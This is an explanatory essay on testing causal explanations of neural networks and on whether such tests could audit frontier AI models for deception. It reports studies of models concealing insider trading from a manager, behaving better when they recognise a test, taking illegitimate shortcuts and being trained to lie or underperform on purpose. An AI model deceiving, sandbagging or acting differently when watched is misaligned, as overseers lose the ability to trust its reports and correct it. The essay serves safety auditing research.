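# Can causal-abstraction validation scale to auditing safety-relevant behaviour in frontier AI models?

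## How a causal explanation of a neural network is tested, and what an audit needs

Causal abstraction is a relation between two causal models of the same system, one detailed and one simple. It holds when the simple model correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the detailed one. Researchers use it to test explanations of neural networks. They write down a short algorithm that the network might be running, look for where each step happens in the network, change the internal state there, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a general theory of this for neural networks and shows that many existing techniques for studying a network's insides are special cases of it.

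So far, researchers have run such tests mostly on narrow tasks, often in small networks. Safety auditors would like to use them on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which are much larger. These models write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and an auditor may need to know whether one would deceive the people it works for. The model's outputs are one source of evidence, and a tested explanation of how the model produces them would be another, if researchers can get one.

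### A network as a causal model

Geiger and colleagues define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of the others. In an intervention, the experimenter replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value, and everything that depends on that variable changes accordingly.

A neural network fits this definition exactly. It turns an input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. The numbers the layers produce, called activations, are the variables. The weights, which are set during training, determine the mechanisms. Anyone who has the weights can rerun the network on the same input, stop it partway, replace a single activation and let it continue. Claims about a network's structure can therefore be tested much more strictly than claims about an economy or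 a brain.

In a sense, the full list of a network's weights and activations is already a complete causal explanation of it, but that list is useless to a human reader. People want a high-level model, which is a small causal model with a few variables they understand (such as "the sum so far" or "the user is asking for medical advice") and simple rules that connect them.

Comparing a neural network with a high-level causal model requires an alignment map. The map specifies which part of the network corresponds to each variable in the causal model, and is unrelated to aligning AI with human values. For each variable, it names a group of activations and gives a function that translates their state into a value of the variable. Activations that belong to no variable are set aside. The groups are seldom whole neurons, because a single neuron often helps represent several concepts. Researchers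 therefore look for directions in activation space, for instance with distributed alignment search, which learns them by gradient descent.

The formal condition is short. Write *N* for the network, *H* for the high-level model, *i* for an intervention on the network, τ for the translation of network states into high-level states, and ω for the translation of interventions. The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention that the map covers,

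$$\tau(N_i) = H_{\omega(i)}$$

where the subscript means "the state that results after this intervention". There are two routes from an intervention to a high-level result. An experimenter can intervene on the network, run it, and translate what comes out, or can translate the intervention first and run the simple model instead. Both routes have to end in the same place.

### The interchange intervention

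The condition does not specify which interventions to try. An experimenter could set the activations to arbitrary values, but most of the resulting states would never arise on a real input, and the alignment map would not assign them a value. Experimenters therefore usually use an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, the base, but set some of its activations to the values they had when the network processed a different input, the source.

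Let *b* be the base, *s* the source, and ℓ the location that the alignment map assigns to a high-level variable *S*. The network passes the test on this pair if

$$N_{\ell \leftarrow s}(b) = H_{S \leftarrow s}(b)$$

The left side is the network's output on the base after the swap. The right side is the high-level model's output on the same base, with *S* set to its value on the source.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. The hypothesis is that the network first computes *S* = *x* + *y*, stores *S* at some location, and then outputs *S* + *z*.

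Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3), for which the network normally outputs 6, and the source is (4, 5, 6), for which *S* is 9. The experimenter runs the network on the base but copies in the activations at the chosen location from the source run. If the swap replaces *S* and nothing else, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. An output of 12 is therefore a match. An output of 6 is a mismatch, and suggests that nothing at this location affects the answer. An output of 15 is also a mismatch, because the location seems to carry the source's entire sum.

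One match is weak evidence, and this particular pair is weaker than it looks. Suppose the network really adds *y* and *z* first. Swapping that sum gives 5 + 6 + 1, which is also 12. Each number in the source exceeds its counterpart in the base by three, so swapping any two of them has the same effect. A source of (4, 6, 9) separates the candidates, as the outputs for base (1, 2, 3) show:

| What the location carries | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
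|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |
| *x* | 9 | 9 |
| *y* | 9 | 10 |
| *z* | 9 | 12 |
| *x* + *y* (the hypothesis) | 12 | 13 |
| *x* + *z* | 12 | 15 |
| *y* + *z* | 12 | 16 |
| *x* + *y* + *z* | 15 | 19 |

Experimenters therefore run many pairs and report the share that match. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For *n* pairs of base and source,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,N_{\ell \leftarrow s_k}(b_k) = H_{S \leftarrow s_k}(b_k)\,\right]$$

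where the bracket counts as 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they do not. If the adding network gives the predicted answer in 970 of 1,000 trials, its IIA is 0.97.

### Reading an IIA score

A computer can test every input and every swap when the network is very small. Geiger and colleagues built by hand a small network that decides whether two pairs of shapes are alike, meaning that both contain identical shapes or both contain different ones. With three shapes and four positions, there are 81 possible inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources. The algorithm correctly predicted the network's behaviour on all of them, so the abstraction is exact. Nobody can list every input to a language model, so for real systems interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is an average over a sample and depends on how the experimenter drew the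 inputs and chose the swaps.

An average score of 0.97 doesn't show whether the 30 failures behind it are scattered at random or all come from sums with a large *z*. Clustered failures should worry an auditor more, since they suggest that the network does something other than what the explanation describes on a particular kind of input.

Some of the 970 matches may also be uninformative. If the base and the source happen to have the same *S*, the predicted output does not change, so even a location with no influence passes the test. This happens in only 6.7 per cent of pairs when digits are drawn at random from 0 to 9, which does little harm, but the problem is serious for a rare yes-or-no behaviour. Suppose a model deceives on 2 per cent of inputs, and the high-level model has a single variable that determines whether deception occurs. The base and the source would agree on that variable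 in 96 per cent of randomly drawn pairs, so a location with no influence would score about 0.96. Geiger and colleagues (2021) addressed this by singling out the pairs on which the swap changes the predicted output.

A hypothesis can also score perfectly without being informative. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tested the addition hypothesis on a real network. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, until it summed three numbers between 1 and 10 without error, and then tested several high-level models at each layer. Up to layer 4, the network represented the three numbers separately. At layer 11, it represented only their sum. In the layers between, the hypothesis that the network first adds *x* and *y* was more accurate than those that pair *z* with another number, but it was still only partly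 accurate. The network apparently does not compute the sum in distinct steps.

One high-level model got a perfect score at every layer. Its only internal variable is the total, *x* + *y* + *z*, so it just restates what the network does. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model, and they describe a trade-off in which a hypothesis that specifies more about the inside of a network has more chances to be wrong. They also ask how to interpret a hypothesis that passes 70 per cent of its tests. It might be mostly right or thoroughly misleading about the network, and we cannot tell which from the percentage alone.

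### Why probes and ablations show less

Interchange interventions take more work than other ways of looking inside a network, but they provide information that the simpler techniques cannot.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some concept from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about the concept, but the network may not use it. The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues illustrates this with a tiny network that adds three numbers. The network has three internal values, equal to *x* + *y*, *x* + *y* + *z* and *z*, and its output copies only the second. A probe can predict *x* + *y* perfectly from the first value. If the network produced its output by adding *z* to that value, replacing the value with 9 from another run would change the output for (1, 2, 3) from 6 to 12. The output stays at 6, which shows that it does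 not depend on the value the probe used.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues found the same gap in a version of BERT, a 2018 language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes detected the relation between the sentences' object noun phrases at nearly every location the team examined, but interchange interventions found only a few where that information affected the answer.

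An ablation establishes a causal effect. The experimenter destroys part of the network's state, by setting it to zero or an average or by adding noise, and observes how the network's behaviour changes. If the adding network fails after a location is ablated, that location matters, but the network would fail in the same way whether the location held *x* + *y* or *y* + *z*. Geiger and colleagues treat an ablation as corresponding to a high-level model whose only internal variable is an on–off switch. No variable represents the concept or its possible values, so the experiment can show that the network uses a part but not what that part computes.

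Steering adds a fixed direction to a network's activations to push its behaviour one way. It has a related weakness, because it can force the network into states that no input ever produces. Switching a behaviour on this way is useful for controlling the network, but it doesn't show that the behaviour normally arises through the same mechanism.

### Audits and safety cases

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe an audit as a qualified party's methodical examination of what an organisation does, records, builds and claims. The audit aims to provide assurance, so that other people can rely on its findings. For frontier AI, they want independent auditors with secure access to unpublished company information, including model internals. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the two highest are not yet feasible.

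A causal-abstraction test would be one procedure in such an audit, alongside interviews, document reviews and ordinary testing. It needs unusually deep access because the auditor has to read and overwrite activations, and the public interface to a closed model allows neither.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. Car makers, hospitals and, more recently, AI developers have adopted it. The developer would normally write the safety case, and an auditor could then check it.

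An audit needs an argument that sets out the steps from its evidence to its claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for AI because it places evidence directly beneath a claim, with no reasoning to connect them. An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.97, for example, is evidence, but it does not by itself support a claim such as "this model will not deceive its operators".

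### Tests that the model can recognise

The easiest way to audit a behaviour is to test for it directly. For deception, this means putting the model in situations where it could deceive and counting how often it does. This works as long as the model behaves in the test as it would in real use. Recent models often detect that they are in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and some then behave differently.

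peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added one line to the prompt, stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The previous version, Fable 5.1, barely reacted and went from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

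Models can also do worse in a test than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in roughly similar situations from real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Much seems to have depended on how the models interpreted the test. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they inferred its purpose correctly, but 22.8 per cent of the time when they interpreted it as a check of their resistance to malicious instructions.

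Experiments differ on how much a model's behaviour changes when test-aware passages in its written reasoning are edited. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing such passages changed how often a model acted covertly. It also cites work by Knecht and colleagues on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in which similar edits had at most small effects on the answers. An auditor may therefore not know how far off a set of test results is, or in which direction.

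A model's responses may not reveal whether it has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes on six open-weight models to tell test prompts from ordinary conversations. At the best layer, the probes scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet when a second AI model read the responses to test prompts, it found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 per cent of them. The probes show that the information is present, but not whether the models act on it. Steering four of the models along the direction the probes had found could make them mention tests more often, but this does not yet show an effect on whether they behave well.

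In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) writes that Anthropic reported internal readouts linking awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. In the same post, cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimated how the model would have behaved without that awareness.

An interchange intervention is a natural way to find out what a network does when its internal state no longer marks the situation as a test. The high-level model would include a variable for "this is a test". The auditor would run a test prompt as the base and an ordinary prompt as the source, then replace only that variable's value in the base run with its value from the source run. To do this, the auditor would need a believable high-level model and knowledge of where in the network the variable sits.

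### The auditor's steps

For a frontier model, reaching that point and then using the result takes six steps, each with its own obstacle.

1. Model the behaviour. Everyone agrees on what it means to add three numbers. Deception depends on what the model takes to be true and what it is trying to bring about, and the auditor has to turn those notions into variables with definite values before any test can begin.

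2. Propose an algorithm. Any task has infinitely many algorithms that solve it, as Pîslar and colleagues point out. A person can list the sensible ways to sum three numbers in a minute. Nobody has such a list for the way a frontier model decides what to tell its user halfway through a long task, and the test can only judge candidates that someone has thought of.

3. Locate its variables. A variable may lie along directions that cut across thousands of neurons, so the auditor has to search for it. A search with enough freedom may turn up an alignment map that passes the test even though the network does not work that way. *Parasite Features* (2026) is about this danger, abstraction through spurious pathways.

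4. Intervene. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. In the 2021 study of BERT, 1,000 examples gave a million ordered pairs, and the team ran 154 sets of interventions that took 1.15 hours each on average. That model was minute by today's standards. The auditor also needs a rule for when to stop, and Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, works on statistical guarantees that stay valid whenever the experimenter does.

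5. Establish coverage. A good score holds for the inputs and swaps in the sample, and the auditor has to know how much of the relevant behaviour they represent. Pîslar and colleagues also studied a logic puzzle with only 64 possible inputs. If they insisted on perfect accuracy, single hypotheses accounted for half of the inputs or fewer, and the best combination that they report reached 88 per cent. A frontier model's inputs are far too many to list, and the ones that matter most for safety may be rare.

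6. Argue from the result. A validated explanation concerns one behaviour in one version of a model, whereas a safety case needs a conclusion about a whole system in use. The auditor has to justify the move from the one to the other, including what to assume about the inputs that the explanation does not cover.

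## Writing down a high-level model of deception

The auditor first writes deception down as a causal model. A plausible model takes only a few lines, but the interchange test also needs the values of the model's variables in a given run of a real AI system, and those are much harder to determine.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. The definition excludes honest mistakes, as well as falsehoods that a model knowingly states without meaning to mislead anyone. A high-level model of strategic deception therefore has to include at least what the speaker believes, what the listener already knows and what the speaker stands to gain.

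### A model with four variables

Suppose an AI system trades shares for an investment firm. A colleague sends it a confidential tip about a merger, it buys shares, and its manager then asks whether it had inside information. Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues built a scenario like this in 2023, and several research groups have since reused it.

Four yes-or-no variables are enough for a first attempt:

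- *K*: the system's context says that it received a tip.
- *R*: the recipient of the report, here the manager, already knows about the tip.
- *U*: concealing the tip pays.
- *S*: the report says that there was a tip.

An honest system reports what its context says, whatever the manager knows and whatever it could gain. A deceptive system does the same, except when there is a tip to hide, the manager does not know about it and hiding it pays. In symbols,

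$$S_{\text{honest}} = K \qquad\qquad S_{\text{deceptive}} = K \land (R \lor \lnot U)$$

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

| *K*: tip received | *R*: manager knows | *U*: concealment pays | Honest report | Deceptive report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | tip | tip |
| yes | yes | no | tip | tip |
| yes | no | yes | tip | **no tip** |
| yes | no | no | tip | tip |
| no | yes | yes | no tip | no tip |
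| no | yes | no | no tip | no tip |
| no | no | yes | no tip | no tip |
| no | no | no | no tip | no tip |

The two rules differ in only one row, so if all eight situations were equally common, the honest rule would correctly predict a perfectly deceptive system's report seven times out of eight.

Swapping *R* can distinguish the two rules. Suppose that in the base run the system received a tip, concealment is useful and the manager already knows. Both rules then predict an admission. If we copy in the state that carries *R* from a source run in which the manager does not know, the honest rule still predicts an admission, but the deceptive rule predicts a denial. Swapping *U* works the same way if the base is a run in which the manager does not know and concealment is not useful.

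An auditor could also separate these two rules without looking inside the network, by putting the system in the one situation where they disagree. But a denial in that situation does not establish the deceptive rule, because other rules produce it too. The system might deny every tip by reflex. It might deny whenever that pays, without regard to what the manager knows, or whenever the manager does not know, without regard to the payoff. Starting from the row in which the deceptive system denies the tip, the rules make these predictions:

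| Rule | No swap | *R* swapped to "manager knows" | *U* swapped to "does not pay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | admit | admit | admit |
| Always deny | deny | deny | deny |
| Deny when concealment pays | deny | deny | admit |
| Deny when the manager does not know | deny | admit | deny |
| Deceptive | deny | admit | admit |

Only the deceptive rule predicts a denial that turns into an admission after either swap, so the auditor has to run both.

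The choice of pairs also matters here. Under the deceptive rule, swapping *R* changes the predicted report only if there was a tip, concealment is advantageous, and the base and the source differ in *R*. If all situations are equally common, that happens in one pair out of eight. A location with no influence on the report would therefore reach an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.875 on randomly drawn pairs.

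### Reflexes, stories and changed beliefs

Smith and colleagues describe several kinds of behaviour that look like deception, and each of them puts pressure on a different variable.

They adapt a scale of deception in animals from a 1986 book edited by Robert Mitchell and Nicholas Thompson. The lowest level is passive deception. A stick insect, for example, misleads predators by its shape and cannot stop doing so. The next level is conditioned deception, in which an animal responds to a cue. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, and a dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, whether or not it needs the toilet. The highest level is tactical deception, in which the deceiver acts because of the effect on someone else's mind. A poker player who bluffs, for example, would play differently if they had a different view of their opponent.

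One way to test what the dog is doing is to change *R* and watch *S*. If it keeps whining in the same way when its owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably following a habit. The four-variable model works well for simple reflexes like this. Smith and colleagues mention a language model that researchers fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user called Alice. Its rule depends on *K* and the user's name, but not on *R* or *U*, so swapping in other values of *R* and *U* should change nothing.

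Other cases are less clear. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which made the decision. The training data rewarded bias towards certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have been planning to get past the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of phrasing. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, because the training environment was so narrow, but they say only further investigation could settle the question. The case also fits the variables badly. Every sentence in the summary could be true, so *S* would have to measure tone. The incentive to hide the bias was there throughout training, so the network may never have needed to represent whether that incentive was present.

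Role-play causes a different problem, because the deceptive rule can fit the output perfectly even when the model misleads nobody. MASK, a benchmark of honesty, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent at a facility under the White House. The agent has reason to hide a recent incident, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it wrote the answer as a scene from a thriller, describing the agent's posture and adrenaline. In the story, *R* is false because the President does not know about the incident, but whoever wrote the prompt does. The auditor would need separate variables for the character's audience and the real audience, and another for whether the model treats the situation as real.

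Smith and colleagues asked several Google models how likely they were to meet such prompts in actual use. All except Gemma rated most parts of MASK much less plausible than a set of real user prompts. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues point out that the question itself may have prompted this answer, so the answer does not show what the model represented while playing the agent. The share-trading scenario has the same weakness as MASK, since its prompt tells the model to be a trading system called Alpha.

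Even *S* can be hard to interpret. In an early version of another dataset, a user says that a correct answer will help build a bioweapon and demands a single-letter reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. The letter alone would count as a lie, but the full response looks more like a clumsy refusal.

*K* is hard to establish because a prompt can change what a model takes to be true. Deception tests often ask a question in a neutral setting, treat the answer as the model's belief, and count a different answer under pressure as a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and later told it to stop role-playing and describe itself. After MASK prompts, this request almost always led the model to identify itself as Gemini again, and it also worked when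 the prompt had told the model to *pretend* to be Qwen. After a plain statement that it was Qwen, however, it was very hard to get the model to drop the claim. They conclude that the prompt had probably changed the model's belief about itself. If so, *K* changed and *S* followed it, as the honest rule requires, but an auditor who had fixed *K* in a neutral setting would have recorded a deception.

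### Why doubtful labels undermine the test

To predict the result of a swap, the auditor needs the variable's value on the source input. The auditor can calculate this value with simple arithmetic for a network that adds three numbers, but infers the value of *R* from a sentence in the prompt, assuming that the model has accepted the sentence as true.

Wrong labels can lower the score of a correct explanation or raise the score of a wrong one. Suppose a network follows the deceptive rule exactly, the auditor has found the right location for *R*, and the test uses only pairs in which the report depends on *R*. If one source label in ten is wrong, one prediction in ten will be wrong, and a perfect explanation will score 0.90. Consistent errors can do more damage. If the model treats every "manager does not know" example as fiction and denies the tip for that reason, a location that encodes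 "this is fiction" could pass every test of *R*.

The auditor cannot determine the labels just by asking the model, because the model's honesty is in doubt. Smith and colleagues trace this difficulty to how people attribute beliefs in general. If we know any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often guess the third. We have a fair idea of what animals want, such as food and escape, so we can infer their beliefs from their behaviour. We are unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its desires. A model that only converses also takes no other actions that could contradict what it says.

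There may not always be a correct high-level model to find. Smith and colleagues take the pragmatic view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps to predict what the system does. Several sets of beliefs and goals might then fit equally well. A network could also follow the deceptive rule in its outputs without containing anything that corresponds to *R* or *U*. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack because its search keeps finding good moves, although no part of the program represents that attack. Interchange interventions would then fail wherever the auditor tried them. This would correctly show that nothing in the network corresponds to *R* or *U*, but the system would still be deceiving people.

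### Ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues discuss five workarounds and consider each useful but none sufficient. One is to ignore intent and look for known falsehoods, which are statements that contradict what the model believes. Examples of these are easier to produce, and the auditor no longer needs *R* or *U*. But the auditor still needs *K*, so the problems of reflexes, fiction and changed beliefs remain.

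Another option is to take labels from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is usually clear. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models, which struggle to carry out complicated plans without writing them down. But a model may deceive without stating its intent, and the method would label every such case benign. An auditor who validates a high-level model only on written-out cases has no evidence that it covers the unwritten ones, where an internal test would be most valuable.

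Researchers can also train a model organism, a model with a known flaw. But training that changes what a model does may not change its beliefs, or may change them in unintended ways. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven existing families of such models and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They then trained 13 new model organisms and checked their beliefs more carefully. Some act on a hidden belief that the user is female, or male, but deny knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately do badly at maths questions asked in English.

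To check the beliefs, Cooney and colleagues kept only training examples in which the written reasoning clearly expressed them. They also tested some of the models on new tasks where the belief matters indirectly, such as translating a sentence into French when the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The gender models acted on the intended belief in 60 per cent of these cases when built on Qwen 3.5 27B and 78 per cent when built on Qwen 3.6 27B. These checks are better evidence for *K* than a training recipe alone. But Cooney and colleagues point out that this kind of verification is circular, because showing that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore only build verified liars whose lies are detectable in some setting.

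Existing lie detectors scored worse when they were tested with better labels. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's success rates on lies and on honest answers, where guessing scores 0.5. On prompted lies, three detectors based on activations or output probabilities had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained models, their medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. An AI judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning reveals that they are lying. Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors might still contribute to a wider set of auditing tools, but that high-confidence claims about what a model believes are well out of reach. A claim that a network has a variable *K* with a particular value is at least as hard to establish.

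Deception is useful to study "in the wild" because agents take actions, such as editing files, that can contradict their words, but real situations also bring more rival explanations for the same behaviour. A compromise is to build an environment that records the facts. *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) uses five, including a card game in which players announce cards that they have laid face down. The program labels an announcement deceptive if it does not match the cards, so nobody has to judge. This gives firm values for *K* and *S*, but not for what the model expected its opponent to believe. In a maze game, any advice that departs from the shortest route counts as deceptive, so the label, as Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge, mixes poor navigation with intent to deceive.

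The remaining workaround is to develop a method on simple cases and hope that it generalises. It may well generalise, but showing this requires clear examples of strategic deception. Smith and colleagues suggest one way to get evidence without labelling individual statements. Two equally skilled players play a game that rewards lying, and one gets a lie detector. If the detector works, that player should win more often. This could validate a detector as a whole, but an interchange intervention would still need a value for each variable in each run.

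### Testing the variables through prompts

An auditor can also write the intended values of *R* and *U* into the prompt and check whether the model's answers change. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) did this with two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to separate four mistakes people make when inferring a deceptive mechanism from deceptive-looking behaviour.

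The starting point is a thought experiment in which two fair coin flips determine what a system says. The first determines whether it says it will trade on inside information, and the second whether it says it will admit this. A quarter of the time, the system says it will trade and keep quiet about it, but no part of it has chosen to mislead anyone.

Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the model had made the choice earlier. In one experiment, the models received ten options and an instruction to choose one secretly and reply only with "DONE". Every run contained the same text up to that point, so every run was in the same internal state and none could contain a choice of its own. When asked later, the models gave answers spread across the ten options. When the prompt had stated a secret choice, they put about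 99.9 per cent of their probability on it. *K* therefore has to refer to something already present when the model answers, because a belief that the model reports under later questioning may not have existed at that time.

Selection misattribution means treating an output as the model's preference when chance selected it. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a separate sampling step usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Shkolnikov showed the models an equipment log and asked questions about it. When the sampling settings left a false answer possible, about one sampled answer in five was false, even when the model had given the truthful answer a higher probability. *S* should therefore stand for the model's preference between the truthful and false answers before sampling.

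Utility misattribution, the mistake that bears most directly on *R* and *U*, is taking a preference for a false answer as evidence of deceit without showing that the advantage of misleading someone contributes to that preference. Shkolnikov used a version of the share-trading scenario in which the manager, Amy, either knew nothing about the origin of the trade or had already seen the tip. The measure of concealment was the concealing answer's share of the combined probability of the concealing and truthful answers. On average, Amy's ignorance raised this share by 33 percentage points in Gemma and by 13 in Qwen.

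Those averages combine two kinds of question that gave very different results. Some were framed positively, such as whether the system had received inside information, so answering "no" concealed the tip, while others were framed negatively, such as whether the system had been unaware of the merger, so answering "yes" concealed it.

| Increase in concealment when Amy does not know | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen 3.6 27B |
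|---|---|---|
| All questions | 33 points | 13 points |
| Positively framed questions | 59 points | 25 points |
| Negatively framed questions | 8 points | 1 point |

If the models first computed "admit" or "deny" and then put that choice into words, the framing of the question should matter little. The effect has the same direction throughout, so *R* seems to matter somehow, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the wording. An auditor who tested only positively framed questions would get a much cleaner result than the behaviour justifies.

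The result also conflicts with the deceptive rule. In this comparison, the prompt said that the report would not affect the gains either way. This makes *U* false, so the rule predicts an admission whether or not Amy knows. Either *U* is not required for concealment, or the models were responding to some other downside of being found out, which the payoff sentence did not remove. Management's disapproval of the trade, which the prompt does mention, could be such a downside.

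Shkolnikov could not determine the role of the payoff, *U*. The study first checked whether the models understood the payoff, for example by asking whether naming the source would forfeit the position's gains. Their answers fell below the required standard in the conditions that mattered, so a weak response to the payoff might only mean that the models had not understood it. Exploratory results also suggest that *U* is too simple. When concealment forfeited the gains, telling the model to maximise returns still increased concealment, by 3 points for Gemma and 4 for Qwen. When the prompt distinguished Alpha's fictional profits from a score for the model's own performance, both affected the answers and the score had the larger effect, so an auditor would have to specify whose payoff *U* describes.

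The last mistake, emergence misattribution, is to credit the model with inventing a strategy that the prompt or the training data supplied. Shkolnikov compared a prompt that gave only an objective and a reason for concealment with one that also spelled out the tactic. Adding the tactic raised concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, though this comparison was not preregistered. The four-variable model does not represent where a strategy came from, since a network could follow the same deceptive rule whether it had copied the strategy or worked it out.

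All these experiments change the prompt, so they show that the description of Amy affects the answer, but not that the network contains a variable for what Amy knows. The descriptions also differ in other ways. For example, the version in which Amy knows repeats that the system heard about the merger before it was public, and that reminder alone might make an admission more likely. A follow-up with more carefully graded descriptions of Amy's knowledge did not establish that the effect works through what the report would lead her to believe. To test for an internal variable, the auditor would keep the prompt in which Amy knows nothing and copy in only the state thought to carry *R* from a run in which she knows. If that state carries *R* and *R* drives the answer, concealment should fall.

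### Narrower targets

Strategic deception needs so many doubtful labels that an auditor might choose something easier to specify, but each alternative leaves out part of what a safety claim about deception would need.

| Target | What the auditor has to label | What the audit gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows what in a story | What the text says each character saw | Whether the model uses this to decide what to tell a real user |
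| Stating a known falsehood | What the model takes to be true | Intent, and deception by omission or by misleading truths |
| Refusal | Whether the model declined | Whether the model is honest when it complies |
| Recognising a test | Whether the model noticed while answering | What the model would do if it had not noticed |
| Strategic deception | Belief, the listener's knowledge, the payoff and the report | Nothing, if the labels are right |

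The best causal evidence concerns how models track who knows what. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote simple stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked the model what one of them believes a container holds. They proposed an algorithm in which the model marks each character, object and drink by its order in the story, and later uses these marks as pointers to look up the answer.

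One of their tests on Llama-3-70B shows how specific a good high-level model's predictions can be. The test copied the state at the last word of the prompt from a source story, where the answer was "tea", into a base story, where the answer was "coffee". If the copied state contained the answer itself, the output should change to "tea". If it contained a pointer to the drink mentioned first, the output should change to "beer", the first drink in the base story but not the right answer for either story. Copying the state produced "beer" in layers 34 to 52 and "tea" after layer 56, so the model apparently follows the pointer between layers 52 and 56.

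Prakash and colleagues also tested something close to *R*. When they copied in the state of a sentence saying that one character could see the other, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink the character would have seen. They also report results for Llama-3.1-405B, so researchers can run this kind of test on very large models. The stories were short and followed templates, and each experiment used 80 that the model had answered correctly. The experiments concern characters in a text, and don't show that a model tracks its own user's knowledge in the same way or consults it before deciding what to say.

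Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, show how easily an auditor could mislabel such a variable. They gave models sentences saying that Anna believes a cup is blue although it is really red. Using distributed alignment search, they found a small set of directions whose replacement changed the model's answer about Anna's belief. The same replacement also changed answers about the real colour, with 89 to 95 per cent of the effect carrying over, so it would be a mistake to label these directions "what Anna believes". They seem to hold a colour for whichever question comes up, while other directions determine whether the model answers about belief or reality. A swap intended to change the listener's belief could therefore change *K* as well.

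Work on lying has produced less specific results. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) sets parts of a model to zero to find which ones matter when it produces instructed lies. *Representations in Motion* (2026) copies average activations from lying runs into honest ones to identify which attention heads (components that move information between words) drive lying. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that, in three models with up to 8 billion parameters, many of the same heads affect both lying and agreeing with a user's mistake. The researchers lacked the hardware to run this head-by-head test on models with 32 billion parameters or more.

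Merrill and Srivastava's intervention covers a wider range of deception. They kept a model's written reasoning up to a given sentence, sampled 50 continuations and counted how many ended in deception. Where one sentence made this rate jump, they replaced the activations of a few attention heads with those from an honest continuation. They chose the heads, 0.8 to 8.3 per cent of the total, using only the card game. In the four other environments, the replacement reduced the probability of a fixed deceptive sentence by 31 to 77 per cent, while replacing the same number of randomly chosen heads usually had an effect below 15 per cent. When they instead steered one model briefly as it wrote freely, the rate of deception fell only from 63.0 to 51.9 per cent.

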